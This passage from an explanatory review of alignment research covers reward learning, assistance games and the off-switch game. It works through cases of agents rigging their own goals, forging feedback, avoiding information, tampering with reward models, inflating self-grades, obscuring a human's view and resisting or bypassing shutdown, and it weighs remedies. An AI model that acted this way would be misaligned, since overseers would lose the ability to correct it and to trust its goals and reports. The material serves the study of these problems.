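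Armstrong had met the same difficulty in 2015 with the agent that can bake cakes or cause deaths. Suppose it can produce three of one and only one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It gives each goal a probability of one half, so it expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks about its values, a reliable source will tell it that the harder option is the right one, and it will then score 1. So it doesn't ask, even though asking leaves the expected probability of each goal at one half. Armstrong's remedy is a stricter condition, which must hold for every action a, every fact h and every utility function u:

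E[ P(C(u) | h, a) ] = P(C(u) | h)

As before, C(u) is the statement that u is correct. The chess agent violates this condition because, if the coin lands heads, the swap changes the probability that the agent should favour white from 1 to 0. Armstrong concedes that the condition may be too strict to be useful, and that he doesn't know how to design an agent that satisfies it.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process, usually over a larger set of environments, that has the same averaged reward function e(h) after every complete history and therefore gives every policy the same value. For the child whose parents answer independently, the correct reward function in the substitute process is 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D where both parents say "banker", and 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D where only the mother does. When the child hears "banker"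 from the mother, the two cases are equally likely, so the average is R_B, as under the original rule.

This theorem gives limited protection. It also applies to the chess agent, whose substitute process uses imaginary environments where the coin would land differently if the agent made the swap. The substitute process leaves every policy's value unchanged, so the agent still loses on purpose. A designer therefore needs the right reward functions in the right environments, not just a proof that some suitable Q exists.

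### Accepting a sure loss

A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother now costs 1 point under both reward functions. Asking the mother is worth 9 under R_B and 0 under R_D, while asking the father is worth 10 under R_B and 1 under R_D, so asking the father is better under both. But the child judges each option by the goal it will have after taking it. It therefore compares 9 for asking the mother (under R_B) with 1 for asking the father (under R_D), and asks the mother.

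Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if some other policy is guaranteed to do better under every candidate reward function. They prove that the best policy for an agent with an unriggable process never does this. If the process is riggable, whether the best policy does this depends on the candidate reward functions. For any riggable process, we can replace those functions with others, keeping the probabilities the same, so that the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

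The same incentive can make an agent refuse to learn. In Armstrong's 2015 paper, the agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths has already worked out that it would be told to bake cakes if it asked. Asking and then baking the cake is worth 1. Without asking, it remains officially undecided, and causing three deaths is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent therefore avoids asking because it knows what the answer would be. It correctly judges its actions in each future by the goals it will have there, so this is not the naive mistake of judging future actions by current goals.

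### Why choosing the policy in advance does not help

An updateless agent has these problems too, even though it doesn't let observations change the standard by which it judges its choices. The child decides whom to ask before it has observed anything, and the chess agent decides about the swap before the toss. Neither has anything to update on yet, so updateful and updateless agents use the same probabilities and make the same choice.

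The formula for V(π) shows that the problem is general. Its inner sum combines all the candidate reward functions into one fixed function of the complete history:

R*(h) = sum over R of P(R | h) × R(h)

UDT 1.1 with this utility function compares whole policies at the start and chooses the one with the highest expected R*. If rigging raises expected R*, the chosen policy includes rigging. In the garden example, waiting scores 9 and forging the letter scores 10, so a machine that commits to the best policy the evening before the post arrives commits to forging the letter.

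Armstrong and colleagues point out that R* by itself doesn't reveal whether the learning process is riggable. An agent with a fixed, known taste for letters that say "vegetables" could have the same R*, and there would be nothing wrong with its planning. The fault appears only when we compare R* with what the designer meant the agent to learn, so the repair has to change the learning process. (Even an uninfluenceable process leaves one kind of trouble for updateless agents, when a value hypothesis also cares what the agent does in worlds where that hypothesis is wrong.)

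### Learning what would have happened

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The designer picks a default policy d and defines

Q(R | m) = sum over h of P(h | d, m) × P(R | h)

The right reward function is the one that the original process would have produced if the agent had followed d. The agent can learn about m from its actual actions, but those actions don't change which reward function is right.

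Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If it is told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write one itself. In a third version, it is told to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that message about what somebody else would have written.

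They tested the construction in a small gridworld, a simulated grid of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time. Money lies one step north of the starting square and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and the agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square. Taking the money earns a reward of 10 under R_B, taking the stethoscope earns 1 under R_D, and each step subtracts 0.1 under both. Until the agent asks, each reward function has a probability of one half. The default policy is to walk east to the mother, so for the counterfactual agent the right career is the one the mother would name. Both agents used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The table gives the values of the policies they learned, over 1,000 runs for each setup.

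| What the agent expects the parents to say | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, judged by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any of the four combinations, equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

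When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent walks to her and back before it takes the money, which lowers its reward by 0.4 under both reward functions. It makes the trip even though it knows what she would say, because R_B gets a probability of 1 only if the history contains her answer. When both parents are certain to say "doctor", the standard agent asks neither of them and takes the money, which it values at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the reward function that either parent would have given it, taking the money is worth −0.1.

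The 2.45 in the third row is weaker evidence against the standard agent. That agent asks the father because he is nearer, and it loses points when the mother would have disagreed. But the mother's answer counts as correct only because the experimenters chose a default policy that visits her. If the default had been to walk west, the standard agent would have asked the right parent. The construction stops the agent from choosing its goal, but somebody still has to choose the default policy d, and a bad choice leads to a bad goal that the agent can't influence.

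### Removing the incentive but not the influence

Armstrong's 2015 paper instead lets the agent's goal change while the agent is working, and adjusts the agent's utility so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. The idea, *utility indifference*, began as a proposal about off switches. An ordinary agent has a reason to disable its off switch. The designer can remove that reason by assigning equal utility to worlds where the shutdown signal gets through and matching worlds where a random event blocks it.

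For a change of goal from u to v, the agent's new utility function is

v − E[ v | the change happens ] + E[ u | the change fails ]

The signal passes through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently, so the last term describes something that could happen. Suppose the garden machine expects 10 from growing vegetables, and a message could switch it to flowers, from which it expects 8. After the switch, it counts the value of the flowers, minus 8, plus 10. It expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to hide from the message or forge one. Armstrong proves that such an agent maximises u before the change and v after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the transition.

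The proof also shows a drawback, which is that before the change the agent plans as if it would pursue u forever. A machine that expects to switch from carrots to flowers tomorrow would dig up every bulb today to get one more carrot. It also has no reason to protect the equipment that delivers the message, and might take it apart for materials.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares several remedies using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its reward. When an agent learns rewards from human feedback in the usual way, a path runs from its action to the feedback, then to the learned reward function, and then to the reward. This path allows *feedback tampering*,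 which means influencing the data that teach the agent its goal, but it doesn't prove that the agent has an incentive to do so.

In one numerical example, a user wants diamonds, an expert reports this truthfully, and a fool always says "rocks". The agent has heard from the expert and has two actions left. A search for diamonds succeeds a quarter of the time, and a search for rocks always succeeds. Two searches for diamonds are worth 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Visiting the fool and then collecting a rock is worth 1 to an agent that takes the latest feedback at face value, so that agent visits the fool. The same plan is worth nothing to an agent that evaluates it with its current reward function, or with the feedback it would have received under a safe default policy that avoids the fool.

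Using the current reward function only partly solves the problem. If the agent foresees that new feedback will change what it does later, it tries to avoid both the expert and the fool to keep its current goal. If it plans as if its goal would never change, it neither avoids nor seeks out either of them. Armstrong's indifferent agent behaves the same way, and both designs are weak because they give the agent no reason to keep the user able to correct it.

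An agent that treats the user's true reward function as a hidden fact does want good feedback. But its designer has to specify how likely each piece of feedback is, given what the user wants and what the agent has done, because the agent never observes the true reward function and so can't learn this from experience. If the designer treats the expert and the fool as equally credible, the agent may ask both and average their answers. Even if the specification is right, the agent may want information badly enough to interrogate the user by force. Everitt and colleagues regard the counterfactual method as less sensitive to errors in the specification, because a simple learning rule can take feedback gathered under a safe policy at face value.

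*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2025) makes a more recent proposal similar to utility indifference. It first gives the agent a way to refuse any change of goal without losing value under its original goal, so the agent has no reason to prevent changes by means that would lose value. The agent then receives a reward for each action when it chooses that action. The reward is the long-run value the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all changes, plus a small bonus for accepting them. In Hudson's example, an agent heads for a target past a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and it could make a detour to disable such requests. Under the original goal, the best plan is to go straight to the target and refuse to shut down. After the transformation, the best plan is to go straight there and accept shutdown, because this brings the same value plus the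 bonus. Hudson proves that the transformation removes the incentive to resist changes sent through designated channels, for almost any goal and with no loss of performance up to the first such request. The agent gets the bonus for accepting changes whether or not one arrives, so it has no reason to ask for them.

### Language models that shape their own feedback

The parents and the fool are toy examples, but language models also help to produce the data that define their rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people or other models compare pairs of answers written by the model in training. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and further training makes the first model more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certain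 to be riggable.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show how far this influence can go. They trained a model with seven billion parameters so that, for prompts containing the phrase "can you", it wrote either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time. But the good answers were the ones with the keyword, so the reward model trained on these rankings learned to favour the keyword. Further training raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19.4 per cent to 100 per cent. When the researchers instead generated 16 answers and kept the one with the highest reward, the share rose from 20 to 60 per cent. This method also amplified sexist claims, promotion of particular brands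 and a concern for self-preservation. Existing ways of making the training more robust didn't fully solve the problem without making the answers worse.

The researchers built the link between quality and keyword into the model, so their result shows that a model can steer its own reward function through the comparison data, but not that it would learn to do so because doing so raises its reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) supplied that incentive by using a model's grade for its own work as its reward. On a summarising task, the reward of Llama-3.1-8B rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, both were about 0.20. When the model still graded itself but the grade didn't affect its reward, it overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. So the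 incentive explains only part of the inflation. Both models in the study were small, and inflating a grade is about the simplest form of tampering.

Separating feedback from the action that might corrupt it is an older idea. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) combines human approval of actions with a decoupled way of collecting it, and shows that the agent then has no incentive to tamper for a natural class of corruptions. Africa and Ting caution that decoupling may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, since a flattering grade could still influence whether people deploy it.

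Accurate feedback doesn't prevent every kind of influence. If the garden machine persuaded its owner to prefer vegetables, the nephew could report the owner's wishes correctly, and the machine would have an easier goal without forging anything. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models cases like this by letting the person's reward function change in response to what the agent does, so the same event can be good by the person's old standards and bad by the new ones. It compares eight natural definitions of alignment, and each one either can allow undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious to be practical.

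## How do assistance games choose actions while the goal is hidden?

In the garden example, the owner is away and the machine has only a letter to learn from. If the owner were home, the machine could learn more by watching what the owner does, because the owner knows which crop is right. An *assistance game* treats the human and the machine as teammates who share one reward function, which only the human knows.

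*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known version of the assistance game, called CIRL. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches a person act, assumes that they act well, and works out which reward function would explain their behaviour. This is an awkward way to give a machine a goal, for two reasons. A machine that adopts the reward function of a person making coffee may try to get coffee for itself. Watching someone make coffee efficiently also teaches the machine less than a deliberate demonstration, in which the person would stop to show it where the spare coffee is. In CIRL, the machine always aims to maximise the human's reward, even though it doesn't know at first what that reward is, and the human knows that the machine has to learn it.

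### The parts of the game

Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple:

M = ⟨ S, {A_H, A_M}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ ⟩

S is the set of world states, and A_H and A_M are the sets of actions available to the human and the machine. T(s′ | s, a_H, a_M) is the probability that state s′ follows state s when the players take actions a_H and a_M. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, a_H, a_M; θ) is the reward both players receive if the true parameter is θ, so each θ is a value hypothesis. Both players know the prior P₀ over the starting state and θ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

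At the start, chance picks a state and a θ. The human sees both, but the machine sees only the state. At every later step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The value of a pair of policies is

J(π_H, π_M) = sum over θ of P₀(θ) × E[ sum over t of γᵗ × R(s_t, a_H, a_M; θ) | θ, π_H, π_M ]

Nothing the machine does can change θ, so the learning process is what Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable. A machine that understood the game would therefore gain nothing from a forged letter. CIRL doesn't determine the exchange rate between goals, so whoever specifies R and P₀ still has to choose one.

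### One planner for two players

When two players plan separately with different information, general methods for solving their game take time that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both players can see, but not θ.

Before each step, the coordinator tells the machine which action to take and gives the human a rule δ that assigns an action to each goal, such as "if you want vegetables do this, and if you want flowers do that". The human takes the action that δ assigns to the true goal θ. The coordinator sees this action, uses the rule to work out which goals fit it, and updates its probabilities for θ. It then issues the next pair of instructions.

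The game is now a single-agent decision problem with a hidden state, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| possible hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy with the same expected reward. It follows that at least one best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's current probabilities for θ.

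The coordinator in the garden is hypothetical. It represents an agreement that the two players could have made before the human learned θ, and the best pair of policies is the best such agreement. Solving the game therefore means choosing a complete policy before the goal is known, as UDT 1.1 would. The policy specifies what the human does under every possible goal, including those the human turns out not to have.

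Suppose the owner can't talk to the machine, but fills a small pot with vegetables or flowers in the morning. The machine sees the pot and plants the bed in the afternoon. The crop the owner wants is worth 1 in the pot. In the bed, it is still worth 10 if the owner wants vegetables and 8 if the owner wants flowers, and the two are equally likely. The owner has four possible rules for filling the pot, and the machine has four possible policies for planting the bed, so the coordinator has sixteen plans to compare.

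| Owner's rule for the pot | Machine matches the pot | Machine plants the opposite | Always vegetables | Always flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant what you want | 10 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Always vegetables | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Always flowers | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Plant what you don't want | 0 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Under the best plan, the owner plants what they want and the machine plants the same. If flowers appear in the pot, the coordinator's probability that the owner wants flowers rises from 0.5 to 1, and the machine plants flowers. The plan's expected value is 0.5 × (1 + 10) + 0.5 × (1 + 8) = 10. Under the two middle rules, the same flowers would give the machine no information, and under the last rule they would mean that the owner wants vegetables. The machine can't infer what the owner wants from the pot without some assumption about the owner's rule.

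The 9 in the bottom row comes from an arrangement in which the owner fills the pot with the wrong crop and the machine interprets that choice in reverse. The arrangement is stable because neither player gains by changing alone. A coordinator would never choose it, but two players who adapt to each other one at a time could get stuck there, much as the UDT 1.0 agent gets stuck pressing red.

### Deciding early or late

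Except when options tie, the coordinator acts the same way whether it plans everything in advance or decides each step as it comes. Both of the conditions for this hold. R depends on the true θ and on what actually happens, so the machine's response to a pot of vegetables doesn't affect the reward in the branch where the pot holds flowers. And the chance of seeing each pot depends on the rule the coordinator has already issued, not on what the machine would do after seeing the other pot. The tuple can't represent an owner who wants vegetables but also cares what the machine would have planted for a flower lover, because R doesn't depend on what would have happened.

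Things are less tidy if we consider the machine alone. When the owner's rule is fixed, the argument goes through unchanged. But an owner might study how the machine responds to pots and only then decide what to plant, in which case the machine's whole policy affects which pot it sees. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, use a formula that suits this case. It gives the value of a machine policy under θ as

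V_θ(π_M) = max over a_H of r(a_H, π_M(a_H); θ)

where r is the reward in a single round. The machine's policy works as a menu of paired actions, and the human, who knows θ, picks the best pair. This is Kreps's formula again, with the maximum inside the sum over tastes. A machine that matches the pot offers a menu worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 9 = 10, and a machine that reads the pot backwards offers one worth 9. If the machine chooses the whole menu in advance, it takes the 10. If it has come to expect a backwards owner, and only ever picks the best response to the pot in front of it, it stays at 9. The coordinator escapes this because the owner's rule is part of its plan.

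### What the calculation costs

The reduction keeps the hidden state small, but the coordinator must choose among |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_M| instructions at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a person who wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. At each step, each cook can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. The coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 options per step with two recipes, and would have more than four million with ten.

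The planner can skip most of these options. Once it has a candidate plan for the machine, it can calculate the human's best action under each θ, because the human knows the goal. It can then discard every other rule for the human, which leaves four options per step, however many recipes there are. The solution is still optimal. The method also works for a human who makes mistakes, if the chance of each action depends on its value. In the solutions, the human sometimes makes a worse move because it signals the goal more clearly.

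Even a single-round game is still hard to solve exactly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study people and machines that play such a game repeatedly, with preferences that may change between rounds. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the payoff from the best fixed pair of policies unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could efficiently solve a huge class of problems that appear hard.

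The paper also gives two algorithms, one for each player, that together reach this level. The human's algorithm works out good joint plans and rarely switches between them. The machine's algorithm records which responses to each human action have led to high reward, and adapts when the plan changes. The total shortfall from the 63 per cent mark grows no faster than about T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the total grows only as about the square root of T. This advances the theory, but the machine has to see its reward after every round, which many assistants could not do. The human also has to run the other algorithm, which an ordinary user, such as a gardener, will not do.

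### Teaching, and learning on the job

The owner loses nothing by filling the pot honestly, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a game in which the human loses some value by taking an informative action. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be any number from 0 to 1 and only the human knows it. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

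A human who ignores the machine makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. Suppose the machine expects this, so it makes 50 of each after a mixed pair and otherwise makes 90 of whichever item it saw. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and lead to 90 more, worth 45.90. One of each is worth 1.00 and leads to a mixed batch worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.10 later. The mixed pair is better for the human whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

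This undermines the usual assumption that people demonstrate a task by doing it as well as they can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach. In their simulations, which used 500 random reward functions on a grid, the machine estimated the goal better from teaching demonstrations than from expert ones.

The paperclip game still separates learning from acting. After one demonstration, the machine acts on the average of the θs it considers possible and gets no further evidence. In most *reward learning*, the machine likewise estimates a reward function first and then optimises it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) compares this with assistance, in which the machine keeps learning while it works. According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' summary, such an assistant can satisfy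 human preferences better than traditional reward learning can.

In the garden example, suppose the nephew's letter has arrived, and the owner will be back at noon and can order a wrongly planted bed replanted, which reduces the value of the result by 1. A machine that settles its goal from the letter and then ignores the owner gets 8.1 on average. If waiting until noon loses 0.5, a machine that refuses to plant until it is certain gets 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. A machine that follows the letter at once and treats the owner's complaint as evidence gets 9 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9 on average, because it needs correcting only one time in ten. If replanting reduced the value by 6 instead of 1, waiting would be better, so a machine that solved the assistance game would wait.

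### When the human plays differently

A designer can't give the human a rule to follow, as a coordinator can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players is "clearly infeasible in reality". The machine therefore has to predict how people will act, and its prediction can be wrong even in a tiny game.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example that starts with two stacked building blocks. The human adds a third block, then the machine adds a fourth. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

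Let the machine start with probability b that the human wants the wide shape, and let it assume, as inverse reinforcement learning does, that the human builds as if alone. Somebody who wants the wide shape always begins at the side. Somebody who wants the tall one may begin with either block, so they begin at the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the machine's probability for "wide" is

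b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

If b is 0.2, this comes to one third, so the machine still thinks "tall" is more likely. It puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human starts on top instead, the machine is certain the goal is tall and puts its block at the side. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it, however rational the machine believes them to be.

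In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy, the machine works out how a person would play if they foresaw these responses and the machine's occasional slips. Someone who wants the wide shape should start by placing a block at the side, since a slip might then finish it. Someone who wants the tall shape should start by placing a block on top, because the machine's choice is more certain after that move and it slips less. The machine can therefore read a block at the side as "wide" and a block on top as "tall", and both goals earn the full 2 points. Without the slips, the machine would finish the tall shape whichever move the human made, so the two moves would be worth the same and no convention would emerge.

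They prove that one round of this reasoning solves the game if each goal ends up with its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The calculation then takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and machine actions. The paperclip game doesn't meet these conditions, because signalling can reduce the reward and many values of θ have to share three actions.

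But what if people don't teach? With b at 0.2, the average scores are as follows.

| | Human builds as if alone | Human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Machine assumes a lone builder | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Machine assumes a teacher | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The second machine loses points when somebody who wants the tall shape happens to begin at the side, because it treats that move as a deliberate signal. It does better on average only if more than half of the people it meets are teaching. Other researchers have criticised teaching-aware machines for this kind of sensitivity. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a machine responds more to what people do, so people keep more control even if the machine's model of them is wrong. The table partly supports this. The 1.6 in the top row averages people who want the tall shape and always get it with people who want the wide one and never do. With the second machine,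 a person who learns how it interprets their moves can get either shape.

The mismatch is deeper when the human doesn't know θ either. Houlding's shopper, who has never eaten a banana, can't signal a taste for bananas. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the human is still learning which of several options pays best. In simulations, a machine that correctly modeled how the person learned improved the results of all four imperfect learning strategies tested. A machine that wrongly assumed the person was choosing almost optimally could leave them worse off than with no help.

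*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) drops the estimate of θ. The machine tries to increase the human's *empowerment*, which is roughly how much the human's actions influence what happens later. This removes the risk of acting on a slightly wrong reward function. The method suits preparatory work such as digging the garden bed, but planting reduces the human's options, so a machine that maximizes only empowerment may have little reason to plant anything.

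### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with small sets of goals, usually about ten. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft sees the plan of a house and builds it block by block in a space measuring 11 by 10 by 10. The assistant can move, place blocks and break blocks in the same space, but it can't see the plan. Each correct change to the building earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

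The coordinator's method is impractical here because its rule from goals to actions would need an entry for every possible house. Laidlaw and colleagues instead fix a model of the human and look for the assistant's best response to it. Shah and colleagues had shown that this problem is an ordinary POMDP in which the human is part of the environment.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard trial-and-error method. The resulting assistant built essentially none of the house, and adjustments to the training raised its share to only 7 per cent. Early in training, most blocks the assistant places by guessing are wrong, so it learns to do almost nothing. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the human from working so that it could do the work itself.

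The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network uses the history so far to predict which block the human wants in each position and what the human will do next. It also suggests actions and estimates how well the rest of the game will go. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations before the assistant acts. The design extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level, to a game where the assistant can't see the score.

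Simulated people trained purely to earn reward built too fast, finishing about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. The best assistants came from a model of the human that imitated recordings of five people and added some planning, which brought its pace close to theirs. The next table compares assistants that worked with this model. The first two follow the usual training of language models. The first learned to predict human building, and the second learned this and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

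| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated human |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Trained to predict human building | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also trained to imitate an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

The results held with real people, who needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants particularly liked how it responded to corrections. When it had built walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks itself.

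This is good evidence that a very large set of goals doesn't by itself make assistance games unusable. But the Minecraft game avoids some of the other difficulties. A correct block is worth 1 in every house, so there is no doubt about how to weigh one goal against another, and the assistant gets thousands of practice houses for which the trainers know the right answer. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with one trained by full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people would find it hard to judge single moves such as a step to the left. They suggest training language models in a similar way, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another checking at the end whether the assistant completed it. An assistant trained like this would have a reason to ask questions when a request is unclear.

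### Several people, and things that one side cannot see

When a machine works for two owners, they may have reasons to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that watches several people choose for themselves and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. A person who expects this may exaggerate their preferences when choosing. Gibbard's theorem, from voting theory, implies that the problem is general. Roughly, any procedure for choosing among three or more outcomes either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes rewards somebody for acting strategically.

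People lose something by exaggerating their preferences if they have to live with the choices they fake. Suppose one owner loses 1 unit of reward for each day she grows the wrong crop in her own pots, but doing so gets the machine to plant a bed worth 6 units more to her. Faking leaves her 5 units better off if she gardens alone for a day before the machine takes over, but 1 unit worse off if she gardens alone for a week. In a sequel with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove a similar result for games in which people first work and the machine then takes over. If people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions, their work reveals their preferences. The result fits a machine that helps a little much better than one that does nearly everything.

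CIRL also assumes that both players see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that an assistant with exactly the human's goals must sometimes block the human's view of something to communicate something more important. Suppose the garden machine finds blight in one corner and cannot speak. If it lays a sheet over the corner, the owner can no longer inspect the soil there, but an owner who knows that the machine covers only blighted ground learns about the blight, which matters more. A ban on obstructing the owner's view would rule out this message, but without one the owner has to trust that the machine isn't using the sheet to hide a bed it has ruined.

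## When does uncertainty about the goal make an agent defer to people?

People who share a garden with a machine will want to be able to switch it off. A machine with a fixed, known goal usually has a reason to resist, since it can't plant anything once it's off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether a machine would leave its off switch alone if, as in an assistance game, it shared the human's goal but didn't know what that goal was.

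The game has one round. The machine is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the machine off, which yields 0. To *defer* is to wait and accept the human's decision.

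Suppose the garden machine could dig up an old rose bed to make room for vegetables. Digging is worth 10 if the owner is tired of the roses, which has probability 0.6, and −20 if the owner loves them. Digging at once is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits for the owner to decide, and the owner always decides correctly, it digs only when digging is worth 10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

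### Why waiting can't lose

A human who knows U and decides correctly lets the machine act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. For every possible value of U, this is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off, so it is also at least as good on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Compared with acting, waiting avoids the losses. Compared with switching off, it keeps the gains. The advantage of waiting over the better of the two alternatives is the smaller of these amounts:

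Δ = min( P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] )

For the roses, the avoided losses are 8 and the gains are 6, so Δ is 6. Δ is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure the action is good.

The argument requires a link between the human's decision and U. If random lightning strikes determined whether the machine stopped, waiting would be worth some fraction of −2, and the machine would do better to switch itself off.

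### Free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose an agent can choose an action a now, or first learn which of several possible pieces of evidence k is true. Good's theorem says that

sum over k of P(k) × (max over a of E[u(a) | k]) ≥ max over a of E[u(a)]

An agent that ignored the evidence and took the action that looked best beforehand would get an average payoff equal to the right-hand side. Picking the best action after each piece of evidence does at least as well on average. In the off-switch game, the owner's decision is evidence about whether U is positive.

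Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out what the theorem assumes. The agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will condition its probabilities on the evidence and then choose the best action. Exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence will come in. Learning is free, meaning it changes neither the available actions nor the utility function, which excludes agents that can influence their own goals. The theorem can also fail if the agent's choice is correlated with the state of the world. For example, in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent refuses a free look inside the box.

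### When the owner can be wrong

Now suppose that the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the right one is. The machine then earns 10 with probability 0.6 × (1 − e) and loses 20 with probability 0.4 × e, so waiting is worth

6 × (1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e

This is below 0 when e exceeds 3/7 (about 43 per cent), and the machine then prefers to switch itself off. But a machine that is more confident about the roses tolerates far fewer mistakes.

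| Probability that digging is good | Value of digging at once | Value of waiting if the owner never errs | Error rate above which the machine stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

In the last three rows, the machine that stops waiting digs without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where the machine is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a different model of human error.

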